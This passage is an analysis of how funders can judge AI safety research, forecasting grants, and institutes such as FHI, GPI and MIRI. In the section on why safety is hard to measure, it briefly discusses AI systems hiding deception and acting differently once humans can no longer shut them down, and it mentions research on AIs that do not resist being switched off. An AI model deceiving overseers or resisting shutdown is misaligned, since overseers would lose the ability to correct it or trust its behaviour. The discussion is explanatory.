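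The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Lakatos explains that this leaves him with a dilemma about funding. If funders cut off every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered. If they don't, it is hard to see what the standard is for. Lakatos replied that he was appraising research, not advising anyone, and that people could honestly continue with a degenerating programme if they admitted its failures. Feyerabend thought this was hardly different from allowing anything.

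A funder has an easier problem than Lakatos did, because it only has to decide whether to keep paying. Suppose a programme costs $2 million a year and has a 50% chance of being workable. If it is workable, it has a 20% chance each year of producing a result worth $30 million, and the work ends once it does.

| Years without a result | Chance that the programme is workable | Chance of a result next year | Expected value of next year's work |
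|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | $3.00m |
| 3 | 34% | 6.8% | $2.03m |
| 4 | 29% | 5.8% | $1.74m |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9% | $0.58m |

The funder should stop after four years without a result, because a fifth year would cost $2 million for an expected return of $1.74 million. At that point the programme still has a 29% chance of being workable, so the funder is not declaring it unworkable, and someone with more optimistic estimates may sensibly take over. If a result were worth $100 million, the funder should continue for ten years. It should stop sooner if results lose value as powerful AI gets closer.

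These figures are guesses, but the funder can write them down at the start. Supporters who want an extension then have to say which figure has changed and why.

### Why AI safety itself is hard to measure

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, gave several reasons in 2022 why people can rarely tell clearly whether even direct AI safety work has succeeded. He wished the field were more like car safety, where engineers can crash a test car and look at the damage.

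If an AI seems less deceptive after a change in its training, it may have become more honest or merely better at hiding its deception. Karnofsky compared this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean through seven Tour de France wins but was later found to have been doping. An AI might also behave well while people can shut it down, then behave differently once they can't, like King Lear's daughters after he gave up the throne. Developers cannot test that situation directly, because they are still in control during the test.

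Karnofsky worried that researchers were studying systems much weaker than the ones they feared, like trying to learn human medicine from mice alone. He also worried that systems far beyond human ability might be as hard to prepare for as a first meeting with aliens.

Evidence about meta-level claims can reasonably be slow to arrive. If it takes a long time to tell whether a safety technique works, it will also take a long time to tell whether a funder has become better at choosing techniques. It would be unreasonable to ask priorities researchers how many catastrophes they have prevented.

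But a funder can see within months whether a report changed its grants. If the report was meant to help by changing them and didn't, it has failed, and the funder can tell this without measuring an AI's safety. Success takes longer to establish, because the new grants may be no better than the old ones. Karnofsky's reasons are therefore a much better excuse for lacking proof that meta-level work succeeds than for ignoring signs that it has failed.

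He also expected one of the difficulties to be temporary, because researchers would be able to study dangerous behaviour more directly as AI improved. In 2022 he wasn't sure that an AI could learn to deceive its supervisors even if someone tried to teach it. By 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had real attacks by AI systems to investigate.

The Armstrong problem applies to meta-level work too. Researchers who know that a funder will count the grants their study changes can recommend changes the funder already wanted to make. This is another reason for a funder to list its planned grants before a study begins.

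### Three claims rewritten

Broad claims about judgment, theory and institutions become testable when someone attaches them to a decision. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Broad claim | Decision | Result to observe | Date | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety needs better judgment | Whether a funder sends all its grantmakers on a course | Who is right in 40 cases where trained and untrained grantmakers disagree about which of two funded projects will achieve more | 31 December 2028 | Trained grantmakers are right in fewer than 26 cases |
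| AI safety needs better theory | Whether a funder renews a metaphilosophy grant that it made because AI might be bad at philosophy | How often AI models and graduate students find mistakes that specialists have planted in 200 philosophical and 200 mathematical arguments | 30 June 2027 | The models' shortfall in philosophy is less than 5 percentage points larger than the students' |
| AI safety needs better institutions | Whether an AI company keeps an outside panel that can delay a release by 30 days | Serious faults that the panel finds after the company's staff have missed them | After ten releases, or on 31 December 2028 if that is sooner | The panel finds none |

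In the test of judgment, if the course is useless, the trained grantmakers would be right about half the time and have a 4% chance of getting at least 26 of 40 right. If the course makes them right 70% of the time, that chance is 81%. A funder who starts out thinking these two possibilities are equally likely should be 95% confident that the course works if the grantmakers pass, and 17% confident if they fail.

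A smaller test would settle much less. With ten disagreements and a pass mark of eight, a funder would still be 39% confident after a failure, and supporters could fairly ask for another try. The debate over whether forecasting grants have worked would be easier to resolve if each grant had come with a larger test.

For the test of theory, suppose students find 75% of the mistakes in mathematics and 70% in philosophy, a gap of 5 points. If the models find 95% and 80%, their gap is 15 points, which supports Dai's guess. If they find 95% and 92%, their gap is only 3 points, and the funder has lost its reason for the grant. A developer could also check Dai's explanation by testing the same model before and after training it to please users.

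Finding a planted mistake is easier than having a good new idea, so models could pass this test and still be poor philosophers. The funder would then need a different argument, with its own test, to renew the grant. Dai also feared that people might discover the weakness only after building a powerful AI, when investors would resist any delay, which is a good reason to run the test on current models.

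The test of institutions is hard to interpret if the panel finds nothing. The panel may be useless, or the staff may have become more careful because they knew outsiders would check. The company could test the panel by giving it a copy of one model with a serious fault added on purpose. A panel that misses the fault is not doing its job. If the panel catches the fault but finds no others, the company can check whether its staff now catch more faults than they did before the panel existed. It should decide in advance how large an increase would justify keeping the panel.

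The company could also abolish a useful panel through bad luck. A panel that would find a serious fault in 30% of releases has a 12% chance of finding none if the company makes six releases before the date, but only a 3% chance if it makes ten.

None of these failures would refute the broad claim, because a different course might still improve judgment and a panel with more time might find more faults. But people who propose the next course should give it lower odds of working than they gave the last one, since otherwise they are ignoring the failed test.

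Someone also has to decide which project achieved more and which faults are serious, and people can dispute those decisions too. Popper found the same regress in science, where researchers can test any report of an observation and then test that test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that testing has to stop at some statement that researchers agree to accept. He compared their decision to a jury's verdict, which follows agreed rules and can later be overturned by a court. A funder can likewise choose judges and write the rules before the results arrive. Anyone who rejects the verdict afterwards should have to show which rule the judges broke or bring new evidence.

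## What funding for forecasting has achieved

Forecasting is the best-documented case of spending money to improve judgment, because anyone can check a forecast against what happened. To assess what the money achieved, a funder has to know whether the forecasts were accurate, whether they changed anyone's decisions, and whether the new decisions were better. Researchers have measured accuracy in detail, but there is much less evidence about the effects on decisions.

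### The tournaments that produced superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed completely about how the Cold War was going. He collected economic and political predictions from a wide range of experts and waited to see which came true. The experts did barely better than chance, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

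In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began a four-year tournament to find out whether anyone could forecast better. Five research teams estimated probabilities for about 500 questions on world affairs. IARPA scored their forecasts with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who gives it 50% scores 0.25.

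Tetlock helped lead one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. It trained some of them in probability, put some into groups and gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records. Each year it had roughly the most accurate 2%, whom it called superforecasters, work together. Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the project beat a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. About an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%.

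The comparison with the control group showed that selection, training and averaging can make forecasts of world events more accurate. This finding is better supported than the common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. Arb Research, a consultancy, later reviewed the evidence and found that it did not support that claim.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

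Most questions in the intelligence tournament were about the near future, so forecasters soon learned how they had done. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 this way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament that mixed such long-term questions with short-term ones, partly to learn whether people who are good at the short-term questions hold particular views about the long-term ones.

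The institute recruited 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of discussion over four months. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

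By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the progress AI actually made.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
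| The observed score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The observed score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same improvement in language models, so the true ratio is probably closer to that for a single result, which is between two and four to one.

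Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so their underestimate of AI progress was not part of a general pessimism about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumes nothing will change, or one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the rule that extends the trend.

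The institute found no link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk. The best and worst forecasters gave similar estimates, so a funder cannot use the accuracy scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. More of the questions will resolve in 2030.

### What funders spent

Open Philanthropy began funding forecasting in 2015. It supported Tetlock's research, the public forecasting site Metaculus and several software tools. Its own grantmakers also often predicted what their grants would achieve. Two grants to the Forecasting Research Institute totalled $6.3 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting*. In August 2023 the foundation hired someone to lead its forecasting work, and it later made forecasting a separate programme.

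That programme did not last long. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered $8–10 million for AI tools that would improve forecasting and reasoning, with applications due in early February 2026. On 25 February the foundation announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, lists forecasting among the fields its new Transformative AI Fund will support.

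Marcus Abramovitch, a critic of this spending, roughly estimated the total from effective altruist funders at close to $100 million, though he had not yet added up the grants. Investors have put billions of dollars into each of Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction market companies, but much of their business is sports betting.

Coefficient Giving committed $519 million to AI safety in 2024 and 2025. If better AI safety grants were the only benefit of forecasting, forecasts would have had to make that money about 19% more effective to be worth $100 million. This comparison is unfavorable to forecasting, because much of the forecasting funding was meant to influence governments.

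### The case for stopping

In 2026, after the Forecasting Fund had closed, Abramovitch argued that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting, although he pointed out that he would gain status if people thought it was useful. He was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year and made a five-figure sum on real-money markets.

He compared forecasting to cryptocurrency, where enthusiasts start with a tool they like and then look for a problem. He could name results from other charitable spending, such as hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 lives saved from malaria, but he knew of no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something that matters. He added that if forecasting worked well, funders would be hiring teams to answer important questions instead of building more platforms.

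He attributed the continued funding to culture. Forecasting is an enjoyable game for people who like being right, and moving a market from 57% to 53% feels like useful work, even though the correction is worth nothing to someone who would make the same choice at either figure.

Defenders of this funding could appeal to hits-based giving, the practice of funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few will succeed enormously. Abramovitch accepted the principle but said it required funders to look for the big successes and to stop when none came. Whether he is right depends on why the earlier projects failed.

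If a funder makes ten independent bets, each with a 10% chance of success, all ten will fail about 35% of the time, and an eleventh will still have a 10% chance. But the bets may share an obstacle, such as officials who never use outside forecasts. In that case, repeated failures should lower the funder's estimate of the next bet's chances, just as years without a result should for a single research programme.

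Grants for forecasting platforms, tournaments and research on accuracy probably share an obstacle, which is that they all depend on somebody using the results. Their failures are therefore evidence against funding another grant of the same kind, but weaker evidence against grants that work directly on getting the results used.

One commenter argued that past waste is no reason to refuse a good grant now, and that another $10 million might pay for itself if it finally got forecasts to people who would use them. Seatbelts and childproof medicine caps, for example, were useful long before most people used them. Abramovitch answered that investors should avoid a start-up that says it only needs better marketing. He thought that very useful products spread fast, as chatbots did, and that important people had heard of prediction markets and mostly ignored them. His rule would have been wrong about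 seatbelts, but he had reason to ask for evidence that distribution was the only thing missing.

### Whether anyone decided differently

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote the longest reply. He declared his interest, shared many of the criticisms and said the impact of forecasting research was far from what he had dreamed of. But he thought it had already influenced important decisions. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards to add as their models become more capable and had advised senior American national security officials, though he could not publish most of the details.

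His best public example is Coefficient Giving's call for better benchmarks. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and found that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. Rosenberg said the foundation told the institute that this had helped to inspire the call, and the foundation's public announcement cites the tournament. So at least one funder acted on a forecast. The forecasters had badly underestimated how quickly the scores would rise, but a roughly correct forecast was enough for this decision.

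Rosenberg also listed citations in newspapers and in reports for policymakers. He argued that forecasting should be compared with think tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also hard to trace. A citation shows that somebody read a forecast and found it worth repeating, but not that the forecast changed a decision.

Another participant said that this defence depended almost entirely on AI, and that judgmental forecasting should therefore compete with other AI safety projects for money and would have to meet a higher standard. Rosenberg broadly agreed, since his institute had spent most of its money on AI work, and proposed that funders treat the measurement of AI as a separate field. Coefficient Giving's decision to make its remaining forecasting grants through other funds has a similar effect.

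Some defenders argued instead that forecasting contests had helped identify talented people, even if nobody used the forecasts. Joel Becker, another former leader on Manifold, joined METR and worked on its studies of how AI affects programmers' productivity. Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, and Peter Wildeford co-founded Rethink Priorities. When money is plentiful, it may be harder to find people who can spend it well than to raise more.

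Able people might do well at both forecasting and other work without one causing the other, so Abramovitch asked whether any forecasters had received an opportunity because of their forecasting. A lawyer answered that he could never have joined the research group Epoch AI without his Metaculus ranking, and that he later co-wrote a report on how fast robot production could grow. Abramovitch did not count this example, because the job also involved forecasting.

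One experienced forecaster guessed in 2024 that 30–60% of full-time AI safety staff could become superforecasters if they put in the time. If so, the title of superforecaster does little to distinguish between candidates who already work in the field. It would be more useful for finding outsiders like the lawyer, who lack the usual credentials. The defenders offered less evidence that contests train people, and the same forecaster doubted that a lot of practice helps much.

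### Why officials left forecasts unused

People who had tried to get governments and companies to use forecasts gave detailed accounts of what went wrong. The executive director of the Swift Centre, a British forecasting group, is a former senior adviser at the Treasury and said that, in their experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, while forecasters spend weeks perfecting the wording of a question that no official has asked. People who build AI forecasting tools told the director that they keep having the same problem, because their users want help finding the right question more than they want a probability.

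A forecast may also never reach the minister it is meant for. If a civil servant puts a bare percentage in a note to a minister, a senior official is likely to send it back as too technical. Dozens of officials told the director that they had no time for the large forecasting reports funders had paid for, or that they had never heard of the platforms. The British government and American intelligence each closed their internal forecasting markets, but funders kept paying for platforms and research.

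The director thinks forecasts are most useful for making people state what they believe. In a meeting, everyone can agree that something is "likely". If they have to write down numbers, two of them may turn out to be 40 percentage points apart, and the group can discuss why. This benefit does not require superforecasters or much accuracy.

A founder of two companies that run internal prediction markets blamed politics instead. Over 20 years the companies had worked with more than 150 businesses, agencies and think tanks. According to the founder, those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Managers welcomed forecasts that supported their plans but disregarded accurate warnings about late products and overspent budgets, since acting on one would have meant admitting a mistake or giving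 up some control.

Both authors had a financial interest in their conclusions. The director's group runs workshops for officials and had struggled to get funding for them, and a software supplier is unlikely to blame the software. But they had worked with different clients, and both found that accuracy was not the obstacle, so spending money on more accurate forecasts would have done little for these clients.

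If officials are getting answers to the wrong questions, forecasters can work with them to find better ones. But better questions may make forecasts even less welcome to leaders who don't want to hear bad news. The founder suggested that leaders agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. For example, a company could commit to postponing a launch if its staff put the chance of being ready below 40%. A leader who ignored the forecast would then have to break a promise in front of the staff.

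The founder also defended the size of the grants, arguing that $8 million is less than it sounds because a team that wants to work with an American agency has to pay former officials for introductions, then wait months for a contract that may prove impossible to sign. These expenses explain where the money went, but they also suggest that another attempt would be expensive.

Organisations in effective altruism face fewer of these barriers, and many of their staff enjoy forecasting, but the Swift Centre's director had seen several neglect it in their own decisions and grants. Some grantmakers do predict their grants' results, and their records could show whether this helps.

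### Whether the decisions were better

A forecast improves a decision only if it is more accurate than what the decision-maker already believed. In 2022, a funder who expected rapid AI progress and then deferred to the tournament's superforecasters would have adopted a less accurate view. In that case, giving the tournament more influence would have done harm.

A critic made the same point about Rosenberg's work with AI companies. Superforecasters had put the probability of human extinction from AI at 1% at most. The critic considered this absurdly low and worried that their advice might have weakened the companies' safety policies. Rosenberg replied that most of the work concerned biological and cyber attacks, where superforecasters and subject experts largely agree. That agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both groups also thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal level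 at the Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have probably changed more decisions than any forecasting tournament. One participant in a 2024 discussion guessed that they had moved more charitable money in recent years than any other single piece of research, and 80,000 Hours uses them in its careers advice. Many come from long essays and detailed models rather than averages of many people's quick estimates, and several forecasters in the debate preferred this kind of work. People who acted early on these forecasts will have been right to do so if powerful AI arrives soon, but if it takes decades, some will have given up useful work for nothing. Abramovitch expects the most aggressive predictions to make AI safety look foolish.

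The economist Eva Vivalt, who helps run a forecasting platform for social science, suggested a way to estimate the gains. She and others in the debate knew of organisations interested in forecasts that together spend more than $100 billion a year, though she expected the vast majority to do nothing substantial with them. Someone could find out what share of each budget the forecasts inform and how much they improve that spending. If both figures were 1%, the gain would be $10 million a year, which would take ten years to match the $100 million that Abramovitch thinks effective altruists have spent.

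Abramovitch distrusts calculations that multiply a small percentage by a huge number. Vivalt agreed in general but said these percentages could come from an organisation's records. Records can show which programmes used a forecast, but showing that those programmes did better as a result would require comparing them with similar programmes that had no forecast. Vivalt knew of no randomised trial that had made this comparison and was working on one.

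### AI forecasters

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Rosenberg expected AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster, which would let officials ask the exact question they care about, supply confidential documents and read a full explanation. Abramovitch replied that if AI is going to do the work, funders can wait for it.

AI has since caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Superforecasters were still ahead when the institute published an earlier update, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger described in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The statistician Nate Silver had recently guessed that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match them, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two.

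The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. By October, as Harford explains, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. On this scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and always guessing fifty-fifty scores 50. Superforecasters and the best AI systems had about 30% less squared error than ordinary people.

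*Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison because the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems answer new questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) identifies another weakness. ForecastBench gives entrants the market's price on questions taken from prediction markets, and none of 527 entrants had clearly beaten that price by August. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An entrant could therefore have done about as well as either by copying the price.

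Metaculus avoids the outdated baseline by giving its professional forecasters and AI systems the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score of a team of the ten best AI systems against ten professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
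| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. The four best individuals were still human, though humans had a stronger lead in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest. A funder can now get a forecast about as good as a top human team's for a small fraction of the price.

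AI forecasting removes much of the case for paying people to produce routine forecasts. It may also solve the Swift Centre's problem of unasked questions, because an official can try 50 questions in an afternoon, but it doesn't help if a manager would rather not know the answers. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the real challenge may now be using the forecasts, because decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would change it. Harford adds that groups learn from working through a forecast together. Studies by Tetlock and others suggest that taking part in forecasting tournaments makes people less polarised, a benefit they don't get from reading an AI's forecast.

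### Questions that remain hard

Funders usually need to know how outcomes would differ if they made a grant, not only whether an event will happen. Coefficient Giving made this point in its call for proposals. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax can guide a decision about the tax, whereas learning that a candidate's chance of winning an election has risen from 45% to 60% wouldn't help most people decide what to do.

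Forecasts of this kind are called conditional. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they were significantly less accurate on these than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI was improving but still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a better test.

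Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a funder about a grant's effect. Suppose projects that win a certain grant succeed 60% of the time and projects that don't win it succeed 30% of the time. If the funder picks stronger teams, some of that gap would exist without the money. If those teams would succeed 55% of the time unfunded and receive nearly all the grants, the grant adds only about 5 points. A forecaster who correctly predicts the 60% and 30% rates has therefore told the funder almost nothing about the grant's effect.

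An AI system could separate these effects by forecasting outcomes under many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to give to people but manageable for a machine. To check the results, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it again to see what would have happened otherwise.

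Forecasts can be checked against the real-world results of randomised trials. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked AI models to predict 889 effects from 39 papers that came out after the models' training data ended. The best model's typical error was about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The models did substantially better than forecasts of no effect or of the average effect in other papers. AI can therefore already answer some questions about cause and effect. However, the models could read the trials' written plans, and a grant for a new research agenda usually has nothing so precise.

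The other difficulty is predicting AI progress, and it matters most to AI safety funders. Alexander notes that these funders are unusually willing to act on forecasts, but that forecasters have done worst on AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, which it has since done.

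A list of such surprises can exaggerate the problem, because critics choose them after the fact and some events given a 5% chance are bound to happen. The 2022 tournament is better evidence because the organisers chose its questions in advance. Both groups underestimated AI on all four measures. Rosenberg's institute is now using a long-running panel to look for people who forecast AI well. If it finds some, funders could compare their forecasts with those of ordinary superforecasters on questions that affect a grant, and see which would have led to the better choice.

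## What priorities research and foundational theory have achieved

Paul Christiano wanted funders to pay for research on priorities before paying for the projects it would compare, and some did. The results are harder to assess than forecasts because nobody will ever be able to score the claim that AI is a greater danger than asteroids against an outcome. Three organizations have left enough of a record to examine: the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, both at Oxford University, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. A funder would want to know what each one cost, what it produced, who acted on the results and what would have happened without it.

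### The Future of Humanity Institute and AI risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with three years of funding, and it lasted almost 19 years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes the institute's method as finding a neglected topic, showing that progress was possible, and leaving it once others took it up. Sandberg worked there from its first months and admits that his account is not unbiased.

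FHI's main backers before 2016 gave only about £4 million in total, most of it through an Oxford school that the computing entrepreneur James Martin had endowed. In the early years Bostrom had three paid researchers, who sometimes studied less relevant subjects because a grant required it. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, but a large part of the second grant went unspent.

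By then FHI had produced its best-known work. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's survival, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised. Musk soon made a donation to FHI that Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, calls the first major funding for AI safety work. In 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

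If the book was worth far more than £4 million, the early grants were a bargain, but the later £14.9 million may not have been. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) raised this problem when the foundation made its first large grant. Much of FHI's most valuable work seemed to come from Bostrom, whose research was already funded, so the foundation warned that extra money might achieve proportionally much less.

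The later years still produced work that other people used. Allan Dafoe started a programme on AI governance at FHI in 2017. The programme became FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) explained existential risk to a general audience, and Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, quoted it to the UN General Assembly.

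FHI researchers used humanity's long survival to put a limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk were 1 in 20,000 a year, for example, humans would have had only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 200,000 years. The argument needs care, because nobody would be here to notice if humans had died out. But it supports the conclusion that people now create most of the extinction risk, which is a reason to study AI and engineered diseases before volcanoes.

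FHI researchers also described the "unilateralist's curse", which applies when one person's action is enough to affect everyone. Suppose ten laboratories are each deciding whether to publish something dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 65%. Careful people can therefore do harm as a group unless they coordinate.

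AI risk would probably have reached the public agenda without FHI. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was already worried about it and spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Rapid progress in machine learning would have alarmed other people later. More plausibly, FHI drew attention to the risk sooner, and its value then depends on how much sooner.

The number of safety papers grew by about 80% a year from 2021 to 2025, when *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counted 3,813. At that rate, the field would have published about 2,800 papers in 2025 if it had been six months behind, or about 2,100 if it had been a year behind. But a field that started late might have caught up after ChatGPT appeared, in which case the earlier start would have made little difference to the 2025 count.

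Neither Sandberg nor Ough estimates how long the head start was. Both are also close to the subject, since Sandberg helped build FHI and Ough's magazine receives money from the foundation that was FHI's largest donor. Their accounts are good evidence that FHI mattered, but they don't establish how much.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 to study unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to it, totaling about $17.6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* (2018) describes the first grant, which was meant to pay for three research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars.

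The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists five books and roughly 160 papers, about 100 of them in philosophy. Dividing the grants by the number of papers gives about $110,000 per paper. This figure is crude because outsiders wrote some of the papers, and the institute also ran 20 workshops and several programmes for young researchers. Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad, who both wrote about the regress of deciding how to decide, worked at the institute.

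The institute had no single position on what mattered most. Hilary Greaves, its first director, and William MacAskill argued that effects on the far future should dominate many choices. Thorstad published several papers against that kind of reasoning, including one on mistakes in the usual calculations of the value of reducing existential risk. Funders could at least learn from this work where the two sides disagreed.

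Some of the theory also led to object-level work. Elliott Thornley studied how to build an AI that does not resist being switched off. He proposed giving it incomplete preferences, so that it would not prefer a longer run to a shorter one and would have no reason to give anything up to run longer. Thornley and colleagues then tried to train simple agents to behave this way.

It is much less clear who acted on GPI's research. The institute wanted academics to take up its questions, and it lists 14 places at leading universities that people from its economics programme went on to. It doesn't name a donor or government that changed a decision because of the research. Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion in 2026. To be worth $17.6 million to that foundation alone, the research would have had to make that spending about 1.8% more effective. That is a small improvement, but the institute's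 history contains no evidence that the research produced it.

Eva Vivalt, who took over from Greaves, set out her priorities in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. She noted that the institute's economists had mostly done theory and said she wanted more empirical research, along with psychology and work on AI. Her own attempt to find the best aid programmes had shown that the results of such programmes vary a great deal. She argued that if researchers struggle to predict effects in a field with so many trials, they will find it harder still where there is less evidence.

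Many of GPI's philosophers would have had academic jobs anyway, but might have written about something else. If philosophers elsewhere keep publishing on GPI's questions now that the institute has closed, that could mean either that GPI started a field or that the field never needed it. Counting how many of the new authors had held GPI fellowships or attended its workshops would help settle this.

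### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's theory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a more direct aim. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, explained its strategy to Holden Karnofsky and two machine learning researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic). Open Philanthropy published the transcript as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

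Yudkowsky thought that civilisation was not dealing with the problem of making AI safe, so MIRI should. He wanted to gather people who could map the theoretical obstacles, and then pay them to work on those obstacles. He had little hope that handing a set of results to a careless project 30 years later would work, because he thought the developers would have to design for safety from the start.

Muehlhauser also favored technical work because he expected it to attract very able people and win more attention from academics. And he thought some strategic questions, such as how much harder it is to build a safe AI than an unsafe one, could only be answered by trying.

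Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should plan to build its own AI or produce research for everyone, whether the technical problems it had chosen would be useful in either case, and whether it was reaching the right people. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also thought the more technical safety work people did, the later in development they could add safety to a system. Amodei imagined Google building a powerful visual system within 10 or 20 years by methods nobody fully understood, and doubted that an AI with such a component would necessarily be dangerous.

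The companies now leading AI train large neural networks first and then try to make them behave as intended, which is the approach that worried Yudkowsky. MIRI had anticipated this. Muehlhauser said the fastest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs. He and Yudkowsky were betting that a safer design could be ready in time and that somebody would use it.

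The best-known result of the programme is "Logical Induction", which MIRI's 2016 fundraising appeal describes as a way to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures before anyone has proved them. Leonard Savage had raised a version of this problem with his bet on a remote digit of π. MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote the 2015 paper "Corrigibility". Wei Dai and Rohin Shah were still arguing about corrigible AI four years later.

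Open Philanthropy struggled to judge MIRI's research, so it arranged a review of five results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) reports a consensus among the reviewers that the research would probably not help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had been early to describe the problem of aligning an AI's values and might improve.

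Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million in 2017, although its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) mentions the same doubts. It gave a further $2.65 million in 2019. These three grants were only part of MIRI's budget. Longterm Wiki (2026) puts MIRI's total spending at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023.

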